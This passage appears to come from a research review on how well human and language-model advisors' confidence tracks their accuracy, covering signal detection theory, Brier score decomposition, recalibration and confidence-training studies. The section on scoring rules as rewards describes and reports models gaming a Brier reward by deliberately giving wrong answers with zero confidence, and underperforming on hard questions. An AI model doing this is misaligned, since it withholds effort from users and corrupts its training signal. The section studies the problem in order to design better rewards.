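By symmetry, the same formula holds for "benign" answers. At t = 1 it gives 88% when d' is 2 and 73% when d' is 1. A reader who learned on clear scans to label such an impression 88% will be overconfident on blurred scans if they keep using that label. Over all the blurred scans, this reader would claim 80% on average and be right 69% of the time. A reader who learned on the blurred scans and moved to the clear ones would claim 74% on average and be right 84% of the time. The criterion and the boundaries between labels stay the same in both cases.

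A change in how common the disease is can also harm calibration. If only one lesion in ten is malignant and d' is still 2, "malignant" is right only 45% of the time when the impression is one standard deviation on the malignant side, while "benign" is right 98.5% of the time when the impression is equally strong on the other side. A reader who says 88% in both cases is badly overconfident about "malignant" and underconfident about "benign".

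The boundaries are now in the wrong place because the cases changed. One could call this bias, and moving the boundaries would restore calibration, as the recalibration methods of the next section do. But calibration is a relation between an advisor's labels and the cases it faces, so it can fail when either changes, whereas a criterion describes only how the advisor answers.

### The hard–easy effect

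People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. Ferrell and McGoey explained it in 1980 with a model built on signal detection theory. *A model for realism of confidence judgments* (Ferrell, 1995) describes the version for choices between two alternatives. Each alternative produces an impression, and the difference between the two impressions determines both the choice and the confidence. Fixed cut-offs divide the size of this difference into intervals, each labelled with a confidence from 50% to 100%. If people keep the same cut-offs when the task changes, the same label corresponds to a different accuracy.

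Ferrell's worked example uses cut-offs at 0.35, 0.57, 0.74, 0.98 and 1.2 standard deviations, which fit the answers from an earlier experiment. For a task on which people are right 75% of the time, he calculates that answers labelled 70% are right 70.7% of the time. The same calculation for other labels and tasks gives the following shares of right answers.

| Label | Hard task (60% right overall) | Medium task (75%) | Easy task (90%) |
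|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 56% | 61% |
| 70% | 58% | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| 100% | 70% | 91% | 99% |

Some psychologists had argued that the effect does not occur in sensory judgements, where they expected underconfidence at every level of difficulty. Ferrell answered with data from an experiment by Keren, in which people briefly saw a ring and said whether it had a gap on the left or the right. Large and small gaps came in random order, so nobody could adjust to the difficulty in advance. People got 79% of the large gaps right and 67% of the small ones, and their calibration curve moved towards overconfidence on the small ones. When Ferrell fitted the cut-offs separately for each size, none differed between the two sizes by more than 0.11 standard deviations. The fitted curves still missed the data in a consistent way, which he takes as a sign that the evidence was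 not quite normally distributed.

Baranski and Petrusic tested the effect more directly in three experiments. In the second, twenty students judged lines at three levels of difficulty, and ten of them received no feedback. The following results are for those ten and exclude the few answers they thought were probably wrong.

| Comparison | Right | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
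| Easy | 88.7% | 81.0% | −7.7 |
| Moderate | 76.6% | 77.9% | +1.3 |
| Hard | 58.9% | 75.8% | +16.9 |
| All | 74.7% | 78.2% | +3.5 |

Accuracy fell by 30 points between the easy and the hard comparisons, but confidence fell by only 5. The overall figure of +3.5 describes none of the three groups well. The formula derived above gives a rough check on Ferrell's explanation. Someone who was perfectly calibrated on the moderate comparisons and kept the same labels would claim about 82% on the easy ones and 73% on the hard ones. The students claimed 81% and 76%, so their confidence changed even less than it would have with fixed labels.

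Time pressure had a similar effect. In the first experiment, students who had time to be accurate got 79.6% of the hardest comparisons right, and their stated confidence was 78.3%. Students who had to answer within 450 milliseconds got only 61.7% right, but their stated confidence was 74.7%. The third experiment, on gaps in a small square, showed the same pattern. Baranski and Petrusic sorted its gap positions into easy and hard by how often people had got them right. This exaggerates the effect slightly, because positions where people made unlucky mistakes end up among the hard ones. The line experiments avoid this problem because the distances fixed the difficulty beforehand.

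Ferrell and McGoey's model does not explain two of these results. It predicts that answers labelled 50% will be right more than half the time, because even weak evidence points the right way more often than not, but the rushed students' 50% answers were right almost exactly half the time at every level of difficulty. The model also treats each judgement as based on a single impression, so it does not explain why unsure answers took longer when students were not rushed. Baranski and Petrusic suggest keeping the idea that confidence reflects the strength of the evidence, but using it in a model where evidence builds up over time.

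People who set general knowledge quizzes tend to choose tricky questions. In a study by Juslin, people were well calibrated on randomly drawn pairs of countries but overconfident on pairs that others had picked as a good test of knowledge. Juslin attributed the overconfidence to the selection. Ferrell took the cut-offs that fitted the random pairs, changed only the overall accuracy to the 63% that people achieved on the selected pairs, and predicted the calibration curve for those pairs fairly well. Greater difficulty is therefore enough to explain most of the change, though Ferrell concedes that his model does not explain why people were well calibrated on the random pairs.

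### Temperature and language models

In experiments with people, rewards and penalties move the criterion without changing discrimination. Cacioli tested whether sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most probable one, does the same. He gave 8,000 factual questions to three small models (Llama 3 with and without training to follow instructions, and Mistral) at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence was again the average log-probability of the words in each answer. He preregistered the prediction that between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 the criterion would move and the area under the curve would stay the same.

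The area rose with temperature in all three models and on both sets of questions. These are the results for trivia.

| Model | Area at 0.1 | Area at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The models did not become more knowledgeable, and the base version of Llama 3 fell from 59.2% right to 33.6%. Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answers themselves, whereas a person offered a different reward still looks at the same scan. Higher temperatures also spread out the log-probabilities, which separates those of right and wrong answers more clearly. The c in this table tells us less than a scan reader's criterion does. The models answered every question and never decided whether to accept an answer, so c only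 describes where their log-probabilities lay relative to dividing lines Cacioli had fixed.

The effect of temperature on discrimination looks smaller in the later analysis, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, where Cacioli corrected the marking of the same trials and added Gemma 2. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removed varied by less than 3 percentage points in three of the four models and by about 10 points in the base version of Llama 3. The two analyses use different measures, but the corrected one gives little reason to expect that changing the temperature will make most models' confidence more informative.

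The correction matters even more for Cacioli's claim that signal detection theory reveals differences that calibration measures miss. At a temperature of 1.0, the instruction-trained Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.089 and Mistral 0.112, so Llama looked slightly better calibrated. Mistral scored much higher on a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads, at 1.97 against 1.39, and Cacioli concluded that Mistral discriminated better and needed only a different criterion. But in the same study the area under the ROC curve was larger for Llama, at 0.773 against 0.713, and Cacioli warned that Mistral's d' depended heavily on how he divided up the log-probabilities.

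The automatic marker's errors on long-winded answers also affected these results. A check by hand showed that it had marked 30.1% of the right answers wrong. Cacioli first assumed that this affected all conditions equally, but the marker missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a bias systematically distorts measured discrimination when length affects both the marker and the confidence measure. With corrected marks, the areas are 0.833 for Llama and 0.792 for Mistral, so Mistral no longer leads. The original ECE figures are also unreliable, because the marker had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points, which is enough to shift its ECE by more than the whole 0.112.

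Cacioli's general point does not depend on this example, because A and C have the same ECE and only C's confidence discriminates.

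## Changing one without the other: scoring, recalibration and training

The Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An advisor that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

### The Brier score in three parts

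Take all the recommendations an advisor makes with confidence f, and let o be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the label and the accuracy. The second is the error that would remain if the label were exactly right. Averaged over all confidence levels, this second part equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of o, where ō is the overall accuracy. With w_k for the share of recommendations at level k, the result is the split from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*:

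Brier score = Σ w_k (f_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty here, despite its name, and its best value is 0. Resolution is the spread of accuracy across the confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all four advisors.

| Advisor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after relabelling |
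|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.192 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.192 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.157 | 0.126 |

B scores worst because it assigns 98% confidence to each of its twenty mistakes, and each mistake adds 0.96 to its total penalty. But its resolution is as high as it can be, so relabeling its 99% as 100% and its 98% as 0% brings its Brier score down to 0.

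Siegert shows that both parts are differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the advisor's original score minus its score after relabelling, which for B is 0.192 − 0. Resolution is the score from always stating the overall accuracy, minus the advisor's score after relabelling. A always states the overall accuracy and scores 0.160, so B's resolution is 0.160 − 0.

D scores barely better than A, although only D's confidence discriminates. A user can't tell from the total score alone whether to relabel an advisor's confidence or replace the advisor.

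Resolution and the type 2 AUC both describe discrimination, but they can disagree. Resolution ignores whether confidence is higher for right or wrong answers, so an advisor that claimed 98% when right and 99% when wrong would have B's full resolution of 0.160 but an AUC of 0. Resolution also depends on accuracy. An advisor that was 95% accurate and had the same type 2 hit rate and false-alarm rate as C would have C's AUC of 0.78, but its resolution would be only 0.003, a tenth of C's, because it would have so few mistakes to separate from its correct answers.

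### What a proper scoring rule rewards

Suppose an advisor believes that its recommendation has a probability p of being right, and states q. By the same algebra as before, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. The advisor therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily. A mistake made with 99% confidence scores 4.6 and one made with 99.99% scores 9.2, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

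Some scores look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a model chooses between two options, picking each with the probability it assigns to that option being right, and gets 1 point for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. If the first option has a 70% chance of being right and the model assigns it probability q, the model's average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the model scores best by assigning the first option a probability of 100% instead of 70%. Rewards of this kind are now common in language model training, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that they lead to overconfidence.

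*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score, not just the Brier score, splits into a reliability part and a resolution part, and that a better-informed forecaster has better resolution. An advisor can therefore improve a proper score by stating probabilities that more closely match how often the outcomes occur, or by learning more about its cases.

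### Relabelling and the order of cases

Li and Steyvers write that people can often repair a model's calibration after the fact, but that improving its discrimination typically requires changes to its design or training. Similarly, Zhu and Ebert hold that statistical correction can in principle always fix the reliability of weather forecasts but can't improve their resolution.

The argument that calibration is easy to improve and discrimination is hard to improve depends on four assumptions: relabelling leaves the order of cases unchanged, someone has past cases with known answers, future cases will resemble those past cases, and only new information or training can improve discrimination.

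The first assumption depends on the method. Platt scaling converts each confidence to log odds, x, and replaces it with 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b))), where a and b are the values that best fit past results. For D's record, a is about 0.92 and b is about −1.30. This turns 99% into 95% and 85% into 57.5%, so D's confidences become the same as C's.

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a single number, T. When there are two possible answers, it is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0 and a equal to 1/T. A single T cannot correct both of D's labels. The best-fitting T, about 1.9, gives 92% and 71%, so D would still be overconfident about its weaker group.

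Platt scaling keeps the order of cases as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Where past results break this rule, it merges neighbouring confidence levels, which creates ties. Suppose an advisor made 100 recommendations at each of 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and got 60, 85 and 80 of them right. Isotonic regression assigns 60% to the first group and 82.5% to both of the others. If the reversal between the top two groups was due to chance and their true accuracies are 80% and 85%, merging them lowers the AUC on new cases from 0.65 to 0.63.

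Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this directly in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times and recorded the share of replies that agreed with the most common one. They trained one version of the model to state this share as its confidence. For another, they first relabelled the training targets, replacing each share with the accuracy of answers that had that much agreement.

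| Test questions | AUC before training | AUC, agreement | AUC, relabelled agreement | ECE before training | ECE, agreement | ECE, relabelled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| School arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Relabelling removed most of the remaining calibration error and made no reliable difference to the AUC.

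Other ways of lowering ECE do affect how cases are ranked by confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares methods for getting better confidence from two models that answer questions about medical images. On one benchmark, SteerConf, which combines several replies, had a low ECE but an AUC of only about 0.70 with either model. The paper's own method had a higher ECE but AUCs of 0.93 and 0.88. The paper's explanation is that some methods squeeze confidence towards the average accuracy. Squeezing alone would not change the AUC, so SteerConf must also have ranked cases differently or given some of them the same confidence.

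Relabelling can even improve discrimination if it uses information other than the stated confidence. Someone who keeps separate records for A's geography and chemistry answers can relabel the geography answers 95% and the chemistry answers 57.5%, which turns A into C and raises its AUC from 0.5 to 0.78. The improvement comes from information about the subject, which A's stated confidence did not convey.

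### Past cases with known answers

Relabelling each confidence level separately requires many past cases. If a level's true accuracy is p and its new label is the share right among n cases, the label's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n. D's 85% label is so wrong that even ten cases would usually improve it, cutting the expected squared error from 0.076 to 0.024. Its 99% label is only four points too high, so relabelling it from ten cases would on average make it worse, and breaking even takes about 30. Platt scaling can work with fewer cases because it fits two numbers to all the levels at once, but the true relation between confidence and accuracy then has to resemble a logistic curve.

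*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition* shows that splitting the score of a limited set of past cases overstates what recalibration could achieve. Suppose an advisor's true accuracy at one confidence level is 80%, so the best possible expected Brier score is 0.160. If we relabel that level with the accuracy observed in ten cases, the advisor will score 0.144 on average on those ten cases and 0.176 on new ones.

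In many uses of advice, nobody records the right answer, or it arrives years later. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, training only on agreement among a model's own replies, which can be measured without right answers, raised the AUC on school arithmetic from 0.53 to 0.79. Only the relabelling step needed right answers. With plenty of questions and no answer key, discrimination was therefore easier to improve than calibration, which reverses the usual argument. Calibration also improved, but ECE stayed between 0.23 and 0.37 because a model's replies often agree even when they are wrong.

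### Cases that stay alike

Training on the three sets in the table had mixed effects on GPT-4.1-mini's calibration on other kinds of questions. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Before training, the model had been far too confident on the three training sets but nearly calibrated on TruthfulQA, so the correction it learned from those sets probably went too far on TruthfulQA. On medical and legal questions, where it had initially been more overconfident than on TruthfulQA, both measures improved.

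Changing the advisor can also spoil its calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were tuned on instructions that left out some languages with little training data. In those languages, the models became overconfident but no more accurate. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty in the right answer, reduced the problem. A company that updates its model can't assume that its earlier relabelling still fits.

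Good discrimination can help an advisor stay calibrated when the mix of cases changes. Suppose C and A now receive 40 geography and 60 chemistry questions in every hundred, instead of 60 and 40. Their accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%, so A's 80% is overconfident by 7.5 points. C's two labels are still right because accuracy within each subject has not changed. If the chemistry questions became harder, C's label for them would be overconfident too.

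### Teaching students art history

Relabelling cannot help A without outside information, because A makes no distinctions to relabel. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested whether people can learn to make better distinctions, and whether learning this also improves their calibration without separate training. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and 100 after, half of them easy and half hard.

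In one group, each student received feedback in the form of a personal calibration curve and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised against extreme percentages where these had not been justified. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. A third group did an unrelated task.

| | Feedback on performance | Lecture on art history | No training |
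|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Resolution, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Resolution, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Right, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Right, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

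Feedback on performance made students less overconfident, mainly because they stopped using 0% and 100%, but it did not improve their resolution. The lecture improved resolution but made students more overconfident on the easy slides. Their accuracy on these slides rose by about 7 percentage points, while their average confidence rose by about 14, from 78% to 92%. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students overestimated how much they had learned. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people studied samples of European and American handwriting without being given rules, and their overconfidence fell.

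The separation is less clear when each trained group is compared with the untrained one. Feedback on performance reduced overconfidence significantly more than no training did, but only on the hard slides. The lecture's advantage in resolution was also significant only on those slides. On the easy slides, resolution improved almost as much among the untrained students as among those who heard the lecture.

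This resolution also differs from the discrimination that matters to someone taking advice. Stone and Opel deliberately measured a type 1 quality, how well the probabilities separated later works from earlier ones. Suppose a student always gives either a 75% or a 25% probability that a work is the later kind, and is right three times in four. The student separates the periods fairly well, but is 75% confident in every answer and so has a type 2 AUC of 0.5. The lecture clearly taught students to recognize periods, but this measure doesn't show whether it also taught them to recognize their own mistakes.

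### Training models to recognize their mistakes

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula can extract well-calibrated information about a model's accuracy from its internal activity. The confidence the model expresses in words follows an almost unrelated direction in that activity. If this is right, an advisor can discriminate better without learning anything new about the world, provided that its stated confidence is made to reflect the information it already has.

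Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train this link directly. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate conversations. In one, the model had to answer the question, and in the other, it had to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned 0, and a "no" earned 1 point either way.

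Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights. It scores every copy on both conversations, moves the original towards the changes that scored well, and repeats. They argue that ordinary gradient training has trouble with a reward that depends on two separate conversations.

They compared ESMA with an existing method that trains for calibration. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to "yes" versus "no".

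| Qwen2.5 model | AUC before | AUC, calibration training | AUC, ESMA | ECE before and after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.02 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.04 |

Calibration training removed nearly all of the calibration error but raised the AUC by only 3 or 4 points. ESMA raised the AUC by 7 to 15 points. Part of the gain in the two larger models may come from getting better at the task, since their accuracy also rose by 10 points or more. The smallest model's accuracy fell by a point, so its AUC gain is the clearest evidence that discrimination itself improved.

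Park and colleagues trained the models only on English trivia, but the gains carried over to three other question sets and to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. In the most demanding test, they taught the smallest model facts about invented events and then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. The model became better at telling which of the invented facts it could recall, although ESMA had not used those facts. They measured all these gains with type 2 d', which depends partly on how readily a model claims confidence. ESMA also changed how often the models said "yes", so the size of these gains is uncertain.

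Steyvers and colleagues found a different kind of limit when they trained models on two tasks, stating their confidence in an answer as a percentage and picking which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not improve performance on the other, though both seem to require the same self-knowledge. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both together raised the average AUC of its stated percentages on new subjects by 0.03 more than training on percentages alone. Joint training made a Llama model worse at the comparisons.

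### A scoring rule as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A proper scoring rule seems the obvious reward for training a model to state its confidence accurately. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version by Stangel and colleagues, in which the reward is highest when the model is right with high confidence and lowest when it is wrong with high confidence.

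But a model can also choose its answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is either 0 or 1. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed this loophole by adding a point for a right answer. The reward is then y − (q − y)². For an honest model its expected value is

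p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected value is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, and on such questions the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and collect 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained a small Qwen model on questions that require combining several documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

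| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, where giving up would increase the model's reward the most. The same reward did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. The theory can therefore identify where a model has an incentive to give up, but it can't predict when a model will learn to do so.

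The reward also affects whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. The Brier score penalizes confidence that is 20 points too high as much as confidence that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one error more than the other, and the models mostly leaned toward the less penalized error, as expected.

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar document questions and another on mathematics. They compared their reward with the usual one, which is given only for right answers.

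| Training and reward | AUC, same kind of task | AUC, new tasks | ECE, same kind of task | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, right answers only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Documents, with Brier score | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right answers only | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier score | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Discrimination and calibration both improved, with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, the model trained on documents kept nearly all of its discrimination, but its calibration error was seven times as large as on its training task. Damani and colleagues concede that calibration errors on new tasks are often still high, though they are about half those of the untrained model.

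On the document questions, the highest AUC came from an untrained score, the average probability that the model trained only for right answers had assigned to the words of its answer. This score had an AUC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, which makes it a good candidate for relabelling. On mathematics its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, so an existing signal can provide discrimination without further training only on tasks where it already separates right answers from wrong ones.

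A later study casts some doubt on how much a model learns about its mistakes from the scoring rule. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Qwen model with the same reward. During training, ECE fell but AUC did not rise. Yet on their benchmarks the finished model had a higher AUC than the original, at 0.82 against 0.72 in mathematics and 0.69 against 0.66 on general questions. The benchmark comparison is the better guide to what a user would get, but it doesn't explain why AUC stayed flat during training.

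Wang and colleagues trace the difficulty to how models report confidence before training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many replies were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. They prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value shrinks in proportion as the model uses that value less often, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% will hardly learn when 30% is right.

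Their remedy is to train the model on examples beforehand, in the ordinary way. They had the model attempt each question 50 times and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. They then picked examples evenly across the targets, so that the model practised giving low confidence as often as high.

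| Training | AUC, mathematics | AUC, general questions | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Examples only | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Brier reward only | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Examples, then Brier reward | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

All the training was on mathematics. On general questions, the examples alone made the model better calibrated but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the reverse of what Steyvers and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA. Neither calibration nor discrimination, then, reliably transfers better than the other. The combination did best on both, but the AUC rose by only 0.06 in total on general questions, compared with 0.14 on mathematics.

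Some tasks may provide no signal that training could use to improve discrimination. *Just how sure are you?* includes a medical benchmark on which the models were right only about 20% of the time. Every method tested on it, including those with special training, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51, which is close to chance.

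## Metacognitive efficiency: self-knowledge apart from skill

Metacognitive efficiency is how much of the information available to an advisor about its own correctness is conveyed by its confidence. Unlike type 2 AUC, it allows for differences in skill when comparing advisors' self-knowledge. If two people read the same scans and both base their confidence on everything they see, the one with better eyesight will get more answers right and have the higher type 2 AUC, even though the other wastes none of the evidence.

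### Why the area rises with skill

A reader who puts the criterion midway between two equally wide curves, and whose confidence depends only on how far each impression lies from it, is called an ideal observer because they use all the evidence. When d' is 1, the impressions behind this reader's wrong answers lie on average 0.64 standard deviations from the criterion, and those behind the right answers lie 1.01 away. When d' is 2, the averages are 0.53 and 1.29. Confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones better as skill increases, because the impressions behind mistakes lie closer to the criterion and those behind right answers lie farther away.

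The area for such a reader is

AUC = ∫ φ(t + d'/2) Φ(d'/2 − t) dt / [Φ(d'/2) Φ(−d'/2)], with t running from 0 to infinity

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For every distance t at which a wrong answer can fall, the integral counts the right answers that lie farther out.

| d' | Right answers | Type 2 AUC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
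| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A reader with a d' of 0 is guessing, so introspection can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the type 2 ROC curve therefore depends partly on d'. Fleming and Lau point out that it also depends on the position of the type 1 criterion.

In the laboratory, experimenters can adjust the difficulty of a task until all participants are equally accurate, then compare the areas directly. This is hard to do with AI systems that all take the same test, so researchers need a measure that corrects for differences in accuracy.

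### From d' to meta-d'

Maniscalco and Lau introduced the usual correction, meta-d', in 2012. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the advisor's confidence ratings.

The calculation begins by estimating d' and c from the answers alone. It then derives the type 2 ROC curve that an ideal observer would have at each possible value of d', with the criterion kept in the same relative position (c divided by d'). Galvin and colleagues had shown that the type 1 model completely determines this curve, and that the curves for different values of d' don't overlap. The d' whose curve best fits the advisor's confidence is the advisor's meta-d'. Dividing meta-d' by the d' estimated from the answers gives the efficiency ratio.

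A reader with a d' of 2 might get 168 of 200 scans right and be highly confident in 75 of the right answers and 7 of the 32 wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d' who was highly confident in 7 wrong answers would be highly confident in about 114 right ones. The reader's results lie on the curve for an ideal observer with a d' of 1, so the reader's meta-d' is 1 and the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0.5.

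A real fit uses every level of the confidence scale and finds the values that make the observed ratings most probable. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) introduced a Bayesian version that also shows how uncertain the estimate is and needs less data per person when there is a group to analyse.

A ratio below 1 can have different causes, which the ratio alone can't distinguish. The reader may have lost some of the evidence before judging their confidence, or may have kept all of it but moved the boundary between "high" and "low" confidence from one scan to the next. The ratio can also exceed 1, because people sometimes notice a slip just after they answer, so their confidence reflects evidence that their answer did not.

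The method assumes that the task has two possible answers and that the evidence for each follows a normal curve of the same width. Fleming and Lau also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant. The ratio is unstable when d' is close to 0, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

Researchers long treated the ratio as independent of both skill and the general tendency to sound sure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the ratio and 16 other measures on data from people making two-way choices. To check whether the measures fall when confidence tracks accuracy less closely, he moved confidence one step in the wrong direction on 2% of the trials in one dataset. Average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, and the other measures also fell. He then compared scores on hard tasks with scores on easy ones, and scores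 after artificially lowering the confidence ratings with scores after raising them. The table gives the average change in each score, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Hard to easy task | Low to high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| meta-d' divided by d' | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| AUC divided by the AUC expected from d' and c | −0.39 | +0.09 |

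The ratio removes most of the effect of skill but overcorrects slightly, so people look a little less efficient on easier tasks. Subtracting d' overcorrects more, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* advises against subtraction when independence from skill matters. No measure in the table is best on both counts.

The ratio is also a poor way to rank individual people. Among 70 people tested on six days, the agreement between one day's ratio and another's, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.42 even with 400 trials a day, and 0.16 with 50. Chance affects a language model's ratio less because the model can answer thousands of questions in one test.

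### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral, using the sentence tasks from their test of caution. Each model classified 20,000 sentences as positive or negative and 10,000 in each of the other two tasks. Every sentence went into a new conversation, where the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

| Task | Model | d' | meta-d'/d' | Type 2 AUC |
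|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are clearly below 1. The three models were equally skilled on the first task, so DeepSeek's low area there reflects poorer self-knowledge. Areas are harder to compare between tasks because they closely followed d' across all nine rows, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek's area fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, but its ratio hardly changed, so the drop does not indicate a collapse of self-knowledge.

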